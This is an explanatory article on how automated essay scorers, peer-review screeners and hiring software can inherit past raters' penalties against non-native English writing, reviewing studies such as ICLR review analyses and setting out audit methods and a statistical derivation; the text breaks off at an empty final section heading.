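# Historical Bias in AI-Assisted Evaluation and the Penalising of Writing Linked to Particular Countries

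## Automated evaluators, past decisions and first-language influence on writing

An automated evaluator is software that scores, ranks or filters people's work. Schools, test providers, research conferences and employers use such software to mark essays, review papers and sort job applications. Many of these systems were trained on past human decisions. If the people who made those decisions marked down writing typical of certain countries or first languages, the software can repeat the penalty, even when it has no information about where a writer comes from.

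Suppose an engineer whose first language is Russian submits a paper to a conference. Her experiment is sound and her data support her conclusion, but she leaves out "a" or "the" in a few places and describes a graph by writing "In 1999 the share decreases". The second slip is frequent among Russian speakers, according to *RILEC* (2026), a collection of English errors that stem from Russian. Before any reviewer opens the paper, the organisers run it through a screening program trained on several thousand earlier papers and the decision on each, much like the experimental system that Checco, Bracciale and colleagues built in *AI-assisted peer review* (2021). The program has no rule about Russian, but if papers with these features were rejected more often in the past, hers gets a lower score. Earlier reviewers may have reacted to the English, or the earlier papers with such English may have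 reported weaker research. The program cannot tell which, because both leave the same record of rejections, and in either case the engineer loses marks for something other than her experiment.

### Three kinds of automated evaluator

How much the past weighs on a score depends on where the evaluator gets its standard of good work. The oldest design is a regression on counted features. A designer decides which properties of a text to count, such as spelling errors, average sentence length or total length, and a statistical procedure then finds the weights that best reproduce a set of human scores:

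score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is a count and each w is its weight. The designer chooses what to count, and the human scores determine the weights. For example, if human raters gave low marks to essays with missing articles, the article-error count gets a negative weight. This design is the easiest to inspect, because anyone with access to the weights can read them. It is also crude, because coherence and quality of argument are hard to count.

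A newer approach starts from a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text that can follow plain-language instructions to score or review a document. An LLM can then be fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of one task. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma 3 on 480 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. Each training example contained the official scoring guide, the essay question, the essay and the human score, such as 3.5, with no reasons for the score. The score served as the label, which is the past human score or decision that a model learns to predict. The model had to infer the difference between a 3.5 and a 4 from these examples, so it could learn to reproduce the raters' responses to any feature of the essays, including features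 the scoring guide didn't mention.

The remaining option is to give an LLM only instructions. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, did this with research papers. They adapted the reviewing instructions of major AI conferences into a prompt and asked several LLMs for a full review, with marks for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity and an overall rating from 1 to 10. The prompt supplied no earlier papers or decisions. The past still plays a part, because the model's standards for soundness and clarity come from its training text, which includes many human opinions about good English. Nobody can list these influences as they could list regression weights.

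Test providers have had a practical reason to prefer fine-tuning, since it brings scores closer to those of human raters. The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. Gayed reports that a 2023 study reached 0.388 on 12,100 TOEFL essays by giving GPT-3 only instructions, and 0.605 by adding counted linguistic features to GPT-3's scores, so the designs can be combined. A later study reached 0.78 by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on TOEFL essays, well above both the unmodified GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4 on the same test. These models are all old now, and a current LLM may need less help.

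However, high agreement with past raters is evidence of quality only to the extent that those raters were right. *AI assisted pre screening of biomedical research proposals*, which describes a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish research funder, reports a concern that an algorithm may closely match human reviewers only because it has copied their biases.

### Where such systems are in use in 2026

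Several organisations behind standardised language tests already use automated assessment, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Is the use of AI for Language Assessments Reliable Enough?*, and the results can affect whether a person may study, work or live in a country. In schools, Texas has graded written answers on its state tests with an automated engine since December 2023. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) explains that the state education agency programmed the engine to match the scores people had given to thousands of responses. People review a quarter of the results. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that more schools now question the scores. Their complaint is about computer grading in general, not about any language group. In *The black box of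 AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) look back on a year of using AI judges for pupils' writing at No More Marking, the assessment company they work for.

LLMs have moved quickly into peer review. Leading machine learning conferences now use them in reviewing or allow reviewers to, as Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) note in *Justice in Judgment*. AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, generated a full set of AI reviews for its 2026 meeting in under 24 hours, at less than a dollar a paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and reviewers who answered a survey found these reviews helpful. Journals have started using LLMs too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which uses them to look for flaws in submissions. Employers also use software to sort job applications, where the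 writing being evaluated is a CV or cover letter.

### Historical bias and two faults that resemble it

Historical bias is unfairness already present in the past decisions or texts from which a system learns. It is one of several faults that people call "biased data", which have different causes and need different repairs. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary colleagues. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and she reduces the problem by adding more pictures of women. The other builds a program that learns to predict how suitable job candidates are from ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rates women lower. He also adds more records of women, but this does not help because the new ratings are biased in the same way as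 the old ones.

The smile detector had too few examples of a group, and a collection of essays can have the same shortage even when it looks balanced. TOEFL11, the public set of 12,100 essays on which Gayed tested his model, has exactly 1,100 essays from each of 11 first languages, yet only 15 of the German speakers' essays fall in the lowest band, against 296 of the Arabic speakers'. A system trained on that set would have hardly any examples of weak writing by German speakers. More essays would help with that shortage, but they would not correct any harshness in how raters had scored Arabic speakers.

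A badly chosen target is a separate fault, and it can occur even when every past decision was fair. Conferences accept papers for novelty, fit with the programme and available space as well as for soundness, so a program that learns to predict acceptance does not measure soundness. Suresh and Guttag give a similar example, in which a student's grades stand in for success at university.

They use "historical bias" more narrowly than the sense above, only for faults in the world itself, which would remain in perfectly measured data. In 2018, for example, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and an image search for "CEO" could reproduce that figure accurately and still do harm. They class unfair human ratings as measurement bias, along with badly chosen targets. The wider sense is more convenient for scoring systems, where the main question is whether the earlier raters were fair. But with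 both senses in use, two authors can agree on the facts of a case and name it differently.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a case where something relevant to the task depends on a sensitive characteristic although in principle it should not. No dataset can settle whether it should, because that judgement depends on the construct, the quality a score is meant to measure. An English test is meant to measure command of English, so a writer who omits articles should score lower on it, and a lower average for speakers of one language is not by itself a sign of bias. A review of an experiment is meant to assess the experiment, so the same omissions should have little or no effect on the score, at least while the meaning stays clear. A history essay by a fifteen-year-old falls between the two, and reasonable teachers will disagree about how much the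 English should count.

### How a first language shapes written English

A second-language (L2) writer of English is someone whose first language (L1) is not English. Language transfer is the influence of the L1 on grammar, word choice and organisation in the L2, and it can help or hinder the writer.

Murakami and Alexopoulou, in *L1 Influence on the Acquisition Order of English Grammatical Morphemes*, measured it in nearly 12,000 Cambridge English exam scripts by speakers of Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Turkish, German and French. They took six small pieces of English grammar, among them articles, plural -s and past-tense -ed, and computed an accuracy score for each:

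accuracy = correct uses ÷ (places where English requires the form + places where the writer added it wrongly)

Of the six forms, articles were the weakest for Japanese speakers and among the strongest for Spanish speakers. The pattern reversed for past-tense -ed. Japanese has no articles but does have a past-tense ending, -ta, which works much like -ed. Overall, writers scored about 0.08 higher on forms with a counterpart in their first language. This gap is meaningful because most scores were already close to the maximum. It also lasted. At the highest exam level, accuracy on forms without a counterpart had only reached the level that beginners showed on forms with one. Third-person -s, however, showed no consistent direction, and Spanish has past-tense endings, so a missing counterpart cannot explain why Spanish speakers struggle with -ed.

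Studies of Japanese learners show more fully what a rater or a program would see. Woollaston, Flanagan and Ogata (2026), in *Accurate but Natural?*, cite an earlier finding that Japanese speakers at the lowest level omit 46% of articles. Some also write "It is ramen" for "I eat ramen", because Japanese sentences often name a topic and then comment on it. Japanese does not require speakers to mark plurals, which *Assessing the Efficacy of Grammar Error Correction* (2024) suggests is a reason for their frequent errors in noun number. In their own study, Woollaston and colleagues took 3,830 short texts by 120 Japanese pupils aged 14 to 16 and had an LLM produce two new versions of each, one that fixed only the errors and one in natural, native-like English. Fixing errors raised the frequency of "the" by 18%, of regular and irregular past-tense verbs by 11% and of third-person -s by 27%, which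 gives a rough idea of how often the pupils had left them out or got them wrong.

Correction barely changed sentence length, however. The originals averaged 8.1 words a sentence and the corrected versions 8.2, while the natural versions averaged 14.1. A grammar checker would therefore leave the sentences short. Some of the gap must come from the LLM, which also made the texts longer overall. The writers were young beginners, so the gap should not be taken to represent Japanese researchers.

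Russian has no articles, so Russian speakers omit them in English too. *RILEC* includes other habits carried over from Russian, such as "$5 billions", because Russian makes the number word plural, and "every of us", a word-for-word copy of a Russian phrase. For Arabic speakers, *Trans-EnV* (2025), a framework for testing LLMs on different kinds of English, lists singular nouns where English needs a plural and missing determiners after quantifiers. For Spanish speakers, it includes dropped subjects, which Spanish grammar permits.

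First-language transfer often involves no error. *Style over Substance?* gives two grammatical versions of a sentence from a research paper. The version modelled on native writing begins "Systematically investigating such effects is no straightforward matter", and the one modelled on non-native writing begins "To study such effects in a systematic way is difficult". The second is arguably plainer and better, but software can detect such differences in vocabulary and rhythm.

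Writers can also carry over the order of argument from their first language. Gayed lists rhetorical organisation among the things an L1 shapes, along with errors and word choice. A writer who gives the background and evidence first and the claim last may have followed good practice at home, but a reader who expects the claim in the first paragraph may think the essay is unfocused. A difference in organisation is much harder to count than a missing "the", and any claim that all speakers of a language argue in one way deserves suspicion.

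### Country, first language and variety of English

Complaints about unfair scoring usually name a country, but a country is only a rough stand-in for a writer's first language. In TOEFL11, 58.4% of essays by Hindi speakers are in the top band, compared with 31.5% of essays by Telugu speakers. Both are languages of India, so an average for "India" would describe neither group. The essays date from 2006 and 2007, and the gap reflects who took the test, not the languages themselves. A single language can also be shared by many countries, as Spanish and Arabic are each official in some twenty. Country records can also hide a writer's first language, since a conference will list a Chinese doctoral student at a Canadian university under Canada.

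India, Nigeria and Singapore each have an established English with its own vocabulary and conventions, and many of their citizens use English from childhood. Indian newspapers, for example, write "lakh" for a hundred thousand and expect readers to understand it. Calling this an error or language transfer is wrong, because the writer is correctly following a local norm. A rater who knows only British and American norms will still mark it as a mistake, and a model trained on that rater's scores has no basis for scoring it differently.

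The facts a checker can use depend on what someone recorded at the time. Cambridge asks exam candidates for their first language in a short questionnaire, but a conference typically has only an author's name and institution and has to guess the rest.

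## Checking whether past decisions were fair to non-native writing

A screening program trained on a conference's old reviews will repeat whatever preferences they contain, so someone has to examine those reviews first. They need a rule for what should have counted, because a lower mark for imperfect English is correct in some settings and a mistake in others. Ideally, they write the rule down before looking at any scores, because almost any pattern is easy to justify afterwards.

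### Whether language should count

A test of English measures language ability, so errors should lower the mark. Past raters may still have been unfair if they took more off for one group's errors than for another's. Suppose the scoring guide treats all grammar errors alike, but essays with ten missing articles scored lower than essays with ten misplaced verbs. The raters then penalised Japanese and Russian speakers, whose languages have no articles, more than German speakers with a similar command of English. They may also have marked essays down for things the guide never mentions, such as stating the claim at the end of the argument.

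In hiring, whether it was fair to penalise non-native English depends on the job. A press officer has to write polished English, so a cover letter is a fair sample of the work. For a laboratory technician who will write short notes to colleagues, an error such as "responsible of" in the letter shows very little about the ability to run the equipment. If an employer applied one standard to both posts, its past decisions are defensible for the press officer but doubtful for the technician, and it should not train one program on both.

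Fairness is harder to check in research review, because most publications' reviewing rules mention clarity. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, went through the rules of 56 highly ranked science and engineering publications and classed 83 of the 504 criteria, or 16%, as matters of clarity. Their annotators identified comments on clarity using the definition "Is the paper clear, well-written, and well-structured?", which combines two questions: whether a reader can follow the method and whether the prose is good. A reviewer who cannot work out which data a study used is right to lower the mark. The phrase "despite of" creates no such difficulty, and it appears in about 278,000 Elsevier papers, according to *Journal editors and reviewers need to evaluate papers on scientific merit*, an article on the publisher's website. The same article quotes a cardiology journal whose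 policy is to judge the science and leave the grammar aside. But *A survey of orthopaedic journal editors determining the criteria of manuscript selection* lists poor English among the reasons editors gave for rejecting a manuscript.

A workable rule for research is to count language against a paper only when a competent reader in the field cannot tell what the authors did, found or claimed. Whether the writing sounds native should not matter. Some cases will still be hard to judge. For example, in a paper about children learning a tone language, "development of the tone" could mean one particular tone or tone in general, and a reader can tell which only from the rest of the paper.

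### Errors as a sign of care

Reviewers who hold small errors against a paper have a serious argument. They cannot rerun the experiments or audit the code, so they have to judge that work from what they can see. Free software will do most of the proofreading, so an author who did not bother with it may also have been careless in cleaning the data. One reviewer whom Lepp and Smith interviewed reasoned this way about authors who had not run their text through Grammarly, then wondered aloud whether this was discrimination. Another, himself from China, marked papers more harshly when he thought they came from China, reasoning that studying computer science at an elite university requires a certain level of English. If carelessness or weak training does cause faults in both the writing and the research, the number of typing errors is some evidence about the quality of the experiment.

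But removing the same errors takes some writers far more work than others. *Science over language*, a 2024 editorial, reports that scientists from countries with low English proficiency take nearly twice as long as native speakers to read a paper in English and 51% longer to write one. A paper from Osaka with six missing articles may therefore represent as much care as a clean one from Ohio. Some researchers also have fluent friends or money for an editor, and Lepp and Smith point out that even within a country it is often the upper class who learn to use academic English with ease. Errors are therefore a reasonable sign of care among writers who had the same access to English, but across first languages they largely reflect differences in that access.

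Reviewers may also be inconsistent in treating errors as a sign of carelessness. One interviewee expected them to attribute typos to haste in a Princeton paper but to poor English in a paper from a non-English-speaking country. If errors matter because they suggest carelessness, haste should count against a paper more than poor English. The interviewee's expectation is one person's impression, but a checker can look for the pattern by comparing how past reviewers described similar errors in papers from different places.

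### What old scores can and cannot show

Authors' own accounts suggest a penalty for non-native writing. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, a 2023 survey, compared researchers who had each published one English-language paper. Among non-native speakers, 38.1% of those from countries with moderate English proficiency and 35.9% of those from countries with low proficiency reported having a paper rejected because of their English writing, compared with 14.4% of native speakers. But authors seldom learn how much their English contributed to a rejection relative to the other faults reviewers named, and they may find English the easiest reason to accept. In *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*, a survey of Colombian biologists, 43.5% reported rejections or revisions because of English grammar or style. The survey included no native speakers,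 and its authors said they could not conclude from it that non-native speakers fare worse.

Editors' and reviewers' records avoid the problem of memory but raise a larger one. When one group has a lower average score than another, the gap has several possible parts:

gap in average score = difference in the quality of the work + fair deductions for unclear writing + unfair penalty

Old records contain only the total score, so finding a penalty for non-native writing requires a separate estimate of quality. The only estimate on file is usually the opinion of the same reviewers whose fairness is in question. This makes past human decisions harder to check than software, whose output can at least be compared with human judgments.

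Funding also makes the gap harder to interpret, because a rich laboratory can pay for both better equipment and a language editor. *Effect of English proficiency and research funding on acceptance of submitted articles* (Saposnik, Ovbiagele and colleagues, 2014) examined both factors at the medical journal *Stroke*. Including funding addresses one rival explanation, but submissions with equal funding can still differ in sample size, design or fit with the journal. A link between English proficiency and acceptance would therefore not by itself establish unfair treatment.

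The result of a fairness check also depends on which papers it includes. *A survey of accepted authors in computer systems conferences* found almost no difference in grades between teams with native English speakers and teams without. Grades for presentation, where language should matter most, were statistically indistinguishable, and teams without a native speaker did slightly better on originality (0.65 against 0.60 on a normalised scale). This is evidence against bias, but the data cover only accepted papers. If reviewers had demanded more of non-native teams, the papers that got through would have been better on average, and their grades could have matched those of native teams despite a penalty.

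A change in procedure can sometimes isolate one part of the gap. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* used the records of a research meeting that received about 13,455 abstracts a year. Reviewers saw the authors' names and institutions in 2000 and 2001 but not from 2002 to 2004. The meeting accepted 40.8% of American abstracts and 22.6% of the others when names were visible, and 33.4% and 23.7% when they were hidden. The gap narrowed from 18.2 to 9.7 percentage points. When names were visible, the meeting also accepted 31.1% of non-American abstracts from English-speaking countries, compared with 20.9% of those from other countries.

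Knowing where an abstract came from therefore seems to have accounted for nearly half of the American advantage, although other things may have changed between the two periods. The quality of the English is still visible when names are hidden, so the remaining 9.7 points could reflect better research, better prose or both.

### Reviews at ICLR from 2018 to 2024

The most detailed evidence on language comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. ICLR publishes its reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, which removes most of the selection problem. Lepp and Smith collected 76,453 reviews of 20,827 papers submitted from 2018, when ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers, to 2024.

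Lepp and Smith had no record of anyone's first language, so they assigned each author to the country of the earliest institution listed in the author's profile. They counted a country as English-speaking unless Stanford requires its applicants to take the TOEFL, and put authors from the remaining countries in a "TOEFL-required" group. For each paper, they calculated the percentage of authors in this group, and similar percentages for Asia and for China. The method is crude because it puts Sweden and China in the same group, along with India and Nigeria, where many people write English from childhood.

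Their outcomes were the reviewer's rating, the number of sentences criticising the clarity of the writing and the number praising it. No one could label so many reviews by hand, so they trained two language models on reviews that computer science graduate students had annotated. One model separated praise from criticism, and the other sorted sentences by topic, such as novelty, accuracy or clarity. They then fitted a regression of this form:

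outcome = α + β × (share of authors from the group) + γ × (other features of the review) + u + ε

Here β is the association between where the authors work and how reviewers responded. The other features were the review's length and how much praise and criticism it gave on accuracy, novelty, thoroughness, consistency and replicability. The model also controlled for how international the author pool was each year. The term u is specific to each paper, because several reviewers mark the same one, and ε is the remaining error. Lepp and Smith ran the regression separately on 34,066 reviews from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 42,387 from after it. The table gives β for each period, with an asterisk where it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

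| Outcome | Authors' location | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | TOEFL-required countries | −0.042 | −0.026 |
| Rating | Asia | −0.038 | −0.015 |
| Rating | China | −0.031 | −0.003* |
| Complaints about clarity | TOEFL-required countries | +0.022 | +0.011 |
| Complaints about clarity | Asia | +0.026 | +0.005* |
| Complaints about clarity | China | +0.021 | +0.007* |
| Praise for clarity | TOEFL-required countries | −0.018 | −0.008* |
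| Praise for clarity | Asia | −0.029 | −0.018 |
| Praise for clarity | China | −0.031 | −0.027 |

Before ChatGPT, reviewers gave lower ratings to papers with more authors in TOEFL-required countries, and they criticised the clarity of those papers more and praised it less. The effects are small. The coefficients are in standard deviations, and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.75 points. A paper with all its authors in Asia would have lost between 0.07 and 0.18 of a point compared with a paper with none there, depending on whether the share of authors was also in standard deviations. A loss of that size matters only to papers close to the acceptance line, but a large conference has many of those.

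Every coefficient moved towards zero after ChatGPT appeared. Lepp and Smith call the improvement muted because the error bars of the two periods overlap for most groups. That test is strict, since error bars can overlap even when the difference between two estimates is statistically significant. Their published figures give a change in the Asian rating coefficient of about 2.7 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 2. The change for the TOEFL-required group is about 1.9 standard errors, so "muted" is a fair description there. The clear exception is China, where the rating penalty disappeared, though reviewers still praised the clarity of Chinese papers less than that of others.

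A large benefit to authors who used ChatGPT would also look modest in the average, because Lepp and Smith work from an estimate that only about a fifth of submissions contained substantial generated text. Some of the change may have come from reviewers, who could use ChatGPT too, since a generated review might complain about grammar less often than a human one. Lepp and Smith say they can describe the change but cannot attribute it to ChatGPT.

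A greater difficulty is that papers from some countries may have been weaker on average in these years, in which case the regression would show lower ratings without any prejudice. The paper term u does not solve this, because it is a random effect, which the model assumes is unrelated to where the authors work. A real difference in quality between countries would break that assumption, and part of the difference would end up in β. The counts of praise and criticism capture some of the quality, though only as the reviewers saw it. But if poor English made a reviewer suspicious, and she therefore wrote that the experiments were thin, the regression treats her complaint as a fact about the paper and removes that part of the penalty from β. The true penalty could therefore be larger or smaller than the published coefficient.

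The results on clarity need care because reviewers were supposed to judge clarity, and some of the papers may really have been harder to follow. Lepp and Smith assume that comments on writing express beliefs about language rather than measure it, and the regression does not test this assumption. The lower ratings matter more for checking fairness because they remain after allowing for what reviewers wrote about the science.

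### How reviewers came to read "GPT style"

To find out why ChatGPT had not made more difference, Lepp and Smith interviewed 14 people who took part in ICLR. All had reviewing experience, thirteen had a first language other than English, and one was an area chair, a senior organiser who weighs the reviews of a group of papers. Several said that wrong tenses, missing plurals and long, clunky sentences made them think the author was not a native speaker, and that this impression affected how far they trusted the research.

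Several interviewees said that even when software had removed the language errors, they found other clues that an author was not a native speaker. Words such as "delve" and a flowery style suggested to them that the author had used ChatGPT, and so was probably a non-native speaker. One reviewer said that a paper mostly in "GPT-style" left a negative impression for this reason. Another asked, "if you can't make your writing right, then how can I trust you?", then realised that she had just said the same about grammatical errors. Concise prose with confident jargon suggested a native speaker or an expert. Knowing that reviewers made these judgements, the interviewees edited traces of ChatGPT out of their own papers.

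In Stanford HAI's *How language bias persists in scientific publishing despite AI tools*, Lepp says that a subconscious bias against people from China "will emerge in other ways" once AI tools have adjusted the language. The ICLR figures only partly support this, because praise for clarity stayed lower but ratings did not. Lepp and Smith suggest that ChatGPT made it harder for reviewers to guess where authors came from, which would explain the rise in scores.

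Interviews with fourteen volunteers cannot show how common this is. Lepp and Smith recruited through English-language posts and personal contacts, and people with strong feelings about language were probably more likely to reply. For a check of old decisions, the interviews are useful mainly as a warning that the kind of writing penalised may depend on the date of the review. Any penalty before 2023 would be for missing articles and plurals, but later reviews may penalise polished, slightly ornate prose, which a checker looking only for grammar errors would miss.

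### Giving reviewers the same research in different English

An experiment can rule out differences in research quality by changing only the language. Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) did this in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* because scholars disagreed about whether "linguistic injustice" in publishing existed. Sceptics held that reviewers can separate language from scholarship, and that unequal access to research resources matters more. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues listed eleven studies on the question since 2016, none of them a controlled experiment. They roughly classified four as supporting the idea of injustice, two as not supporting it and five as mixed.

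The researchers took four real abstracts about language and communication disorders and produced two versions of each. For the non-standard version, a native Chinese speaker translated the abstract into Chinese and another translated it back into English. The researchers then corrected any change in the science and made sure that the English was noticeably non-standard but comprehensible. For example, one version has "bilingual children" where the other has "bilingual child". Scholars in the field rated the scientific quality of each abstract on a five-point scale from "fundamentally unacceptable" to "top level of research".

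The planned analysis found lower ratings for the non-standard versions, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Two problems weaken this result. Only 37 of the 102 people who opened the survey rated all four abstracts, and a survey error showed half of the participants every abstract in standard English, so only two of the four appeared in both versions. The researchers therefore tried other analyses. The p-value was 0.184 when they included only people who had finished the survey, and 0.209 when they included only the two abstracts that appeared in both versions. One of those two showed no clear drop in ratings. All the estimates were in the same direction, but Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

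The researchers prefer another comparison, which makes use of the mistake. Participants who saw two of the four abstracts in non-standard English rated those two lower than the other two. Participants who saw all four in standard English did not rate the same two lower, so those abstracts were probably not weaker to begin with. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.033, but this figure is much less reliable because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data.

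The research was identical in every version, so its quality cannot explain these results. However, the survey did not check whether readers understood the non-standard versions as well as the standard ones. If they did not, some of the lower ratings would be fair deductions for unclear writing. The researchers also made the English worse than that of most non-native scholars they knew, so even a solid result would exaggerate the penalty for a typical non-native author. The participants were also answering a survey, with no real decision at stake.

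### Papers about languages other than English

Old reviews can also disadvantage certain countries because of the subject of the research. Two of Lepp and Smith's interviewees felt that reviewers valued their work less because it was not about English. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem, which it calls language-of-study bias, in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. A Korean researcher who writes perfect English can still face this bias when submitting a paper on Korean.

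Under their definition, whether a reviewer's request is biased depends on the paper's own claims. A reviewer may fairly ask for tests on more languages if the authors claim that their method works for all languages, but not if they set out to study only Korean. Unearned praise also counts as bias, as when a reviewer welcomes any paper on a little-studied language without discussing its methods. Because the judgement depends on context, at least three specialists with access to the full papers labelled each of several hundred review passages. They agreed well but far from perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.68. Of the 529 passages that remained after unclear cases were set aside, 73 showed negative bias and 17 positive.

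Barkhordar and colleagues tested six LLMs against these labels and ran the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 15,645 reviews from six reviewing rounds. It flagged 100 of 676 reviews (14.8%) of papers about a single language other than English, and 45 of 12,125 reviews (0.4%) of papers about English. For Chinese, the only non-English language with a large sample, the rate was 10.5%. Negative comments on these non-English papers outnumbered positive ones by 71 to 31. In 62% of the 73 negative passages that people had labelled, the reviewer demanded evidence from other languages that the paper had never promised. In 16%, the reviewer played down the paper's importance, in another 12% asked why the authors had chosen the language, and in 9% named English as the standard that the work had failed to meet.

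A fortyfold difference is probably too large to come from labelling errors alone, though the LLM may have inflated it. Gemini was given only the title, abstract and review, and reviewers mention language more often when a paper is about an unusual one, which gives the model more chances to make errors. The type of paper may also matter, because new datasets drew more negative comments than new models did, and papers on other languages may more often present datasets. However, most of the public reviews were of accepted papers, so if biased reviews led to rejections, the true rate is higher.

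The study does not show whether these comments lowered anyone's score, and it has no information on the authors' first languages, so it is not evidence that reviewers penalise non-native writing. It does identify another way a model trained on old reviews could disadvantage certain countries, and editing the English would not prevent it.

### Running the check on one's own records

An organisation has an advantage over outside researchers because it can see rejected work and ask people to mark it again. It should group writers by the first language they state, where they have stated one. If it knows only their countries, it should at least separate India from China and Sweden, which the TOEFL rule groups together.

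The written comments are a good place to start. Several people should independently label each remark about language with the full text in front of them, as Barkhordar and colleagues did. They should separate remarks that name a passage the reader could not follow from remarks about the writer, such as one ICLR reviewer's "A proficient English speaker should correct them". If soundness marks are lower where remarks about the writer appear, and the reviewer records no flaw in the method, those are the decisions to reopen first.

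Checking past decisions works best as an experiment. An editor corrects the English in a sample of old submissions, someone who knows the subject confirms that the meaning is unchanged, and new reviewers each receive one version at random. Reviewers also answer a short question about what the study did, which shows whether a lower mark came from misunderstanding the text or disliking its style. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues did not include such a question. The reviewers also need fixed criteria. In *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation*, the American Society for Microbiology advises reviewers to set their criteria before they start and not to change them midway.

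Sample size limits how small a gap these checks can detect. As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d standard deviations between two equal groups requires about 16 ÷ d² cases in each. A gap of 0.1 needs 1,600 cases per group, and one of 0.04, close to the ICLR rating coefficients, needs 10,000. Giving the same reviewer different papers in both kinds of English reduces these numbers because it cancels out differences between strict and lenient reviewers. A school with 300 marked essays still could not detect a small penalty, so finding no gap would rule out only a large one.

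## How a model learns a penalty from past decisions

A program trained on old scores that contain a penalty for non-native writing will learn some of that penalty whenever the writing itself gives some sign of the writer's background. This happens even if the program never receives a writer's name, country or first language. A short derivation shows why, and how much of the penalty a model will pass on.

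### The penalty inside the best prediction

Suppose past raters took a fixed number of points, b, from every writer in some group. Each past score is then

past score = merit − b × member + noise

Here merit is the score the work deserved, member is 1 for writers in the group and 0 for everyone else, and noise is the chance variation between one rater and the next. Training adjusts a model until its predictions are as close as possible to the past scores, usually by minimising the average squared difference. The prediction that does best on this measure is the mean past score of all texts with the same features. The noise cancels out in the mean, which leaves

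best prediction = average merit given the text − b × probability, given the text, that the writer is a member

The model has no variable for the group and never calculates this probability as a separate step. Its weights produce this result because weights that didn't would fit the past scores less well.

For example, suppose b is 0.5, half the writers are members, and members and others do equally good work. A style marker unrelated to quality appears in 90% of members' texts and 10% of others'. Members therefore wrote 90% of the texts with the marker, and the model deducts 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from each of these texts. Members wrote only 10% of the texts without it, and the model deducts 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 from each of those.

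| Writers | Texts with the marker (lose 0.45) | Texts without it (lose 0.05) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 90 | 10 | 0.41 |
| 100 others | 10 | 90 | 0.09 |

The gap between the groups is 0.32, so the model reproduces 64% of the raters' penalty. The average loss over all 200 writers is 0.25, as it was under the raters, but part of it now falls on people whom no rater penalised. If the group is Japanese speakers and the marker is missing articles, a Finnish speaker who omits articles because Finnish has none loses 0.45, while a Japanese speaker who has mastered articles loses almost nothing.

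Real texts contain many weaker markers, and their effects combine. If five independent features each appear in 70% of members' texts and 30% of others', finding one raises the probability of membership from 50% to 70%, and finding all five raises it to nearly 99%. A model that uses thousands of features can therefore reproduce most of a penalty even if no single feature looks suspicious.

The group's size also matters. If only one writer in ten is a member and the 90% marker is the only clue, half of the marked texts come from non-members. Every marked text then loses 0.25, whether or not its writer is a member, and the gap between the groups shrinks to about 0.20.

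Statisticians know a version of this problem as omitted variable bias. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) sets it out for a regression that predicts salary from education and leaves out ethnicity. If ethnicity affected past salaries and is correlated with education, the weight on education absorbs part of the effect of ethnicity. The size of the shift is

shift in the weight = effect of the omitted variable × covariance of the two variables ÷ variance of the included one

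In the example above, this is −0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = −0.4, which is the difference between losing 0.45 and losing 0.05.

The shift is hard to spot when some deduction for the marker is fair. In an English test, a fair weight for frequent article errors might be −0.3. A model trained on the biased scores would learn −0.7 instead, but someone reading its weights would see only that article errors lower the score, as they should.

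### Why selection can become more unequal

The model's gap of 0.32 is more than a third smaller than the raters' gap of 0.5, which looks like an improvement. But when a conference or employer has a fixed number of places, the result depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the scores. Predictions vary less than the scores they imitate, because the model cannot predict the noise, or any quality that does not show in the features it uses. Suppose past scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group and the predictions have one of 0.6, which is roughly the case when a model explains a quarter of the variation in the scores. Then:

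raters: 0.5 ÷ 1.2 = 0.42

model: 0.32 ÷ 0.6 = 0.53

If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the organisation accepts the top fifth of all submissions, the raters would accept about 26% of non-members and 14% of members, while the model would accept about 27% and 13%. The model therefore makes selection slightly more unequal, even though it narrows the gap between the groups' average scores.

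This happens whenever the share of the penalty that the model passes on (here 64%) is larger than the ratio of its spread to the raters' (here 50%). A more accurate model whose predictions had a spread of 0.9 would reduce the relative gap to 0.36, making its selection fairer than the raters'. The worst case is therefore a model that predicts quality poorly but detects the writer's background well. An operator can also do harm by stretching the model's scores to match the raters' spread, perhaps to make them look familiar to users. Doubling the spread from 0.6 to 1.2 would double the gap to 0.64, which is larger than the raters' own gap.

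### Copying decisions or predicting results

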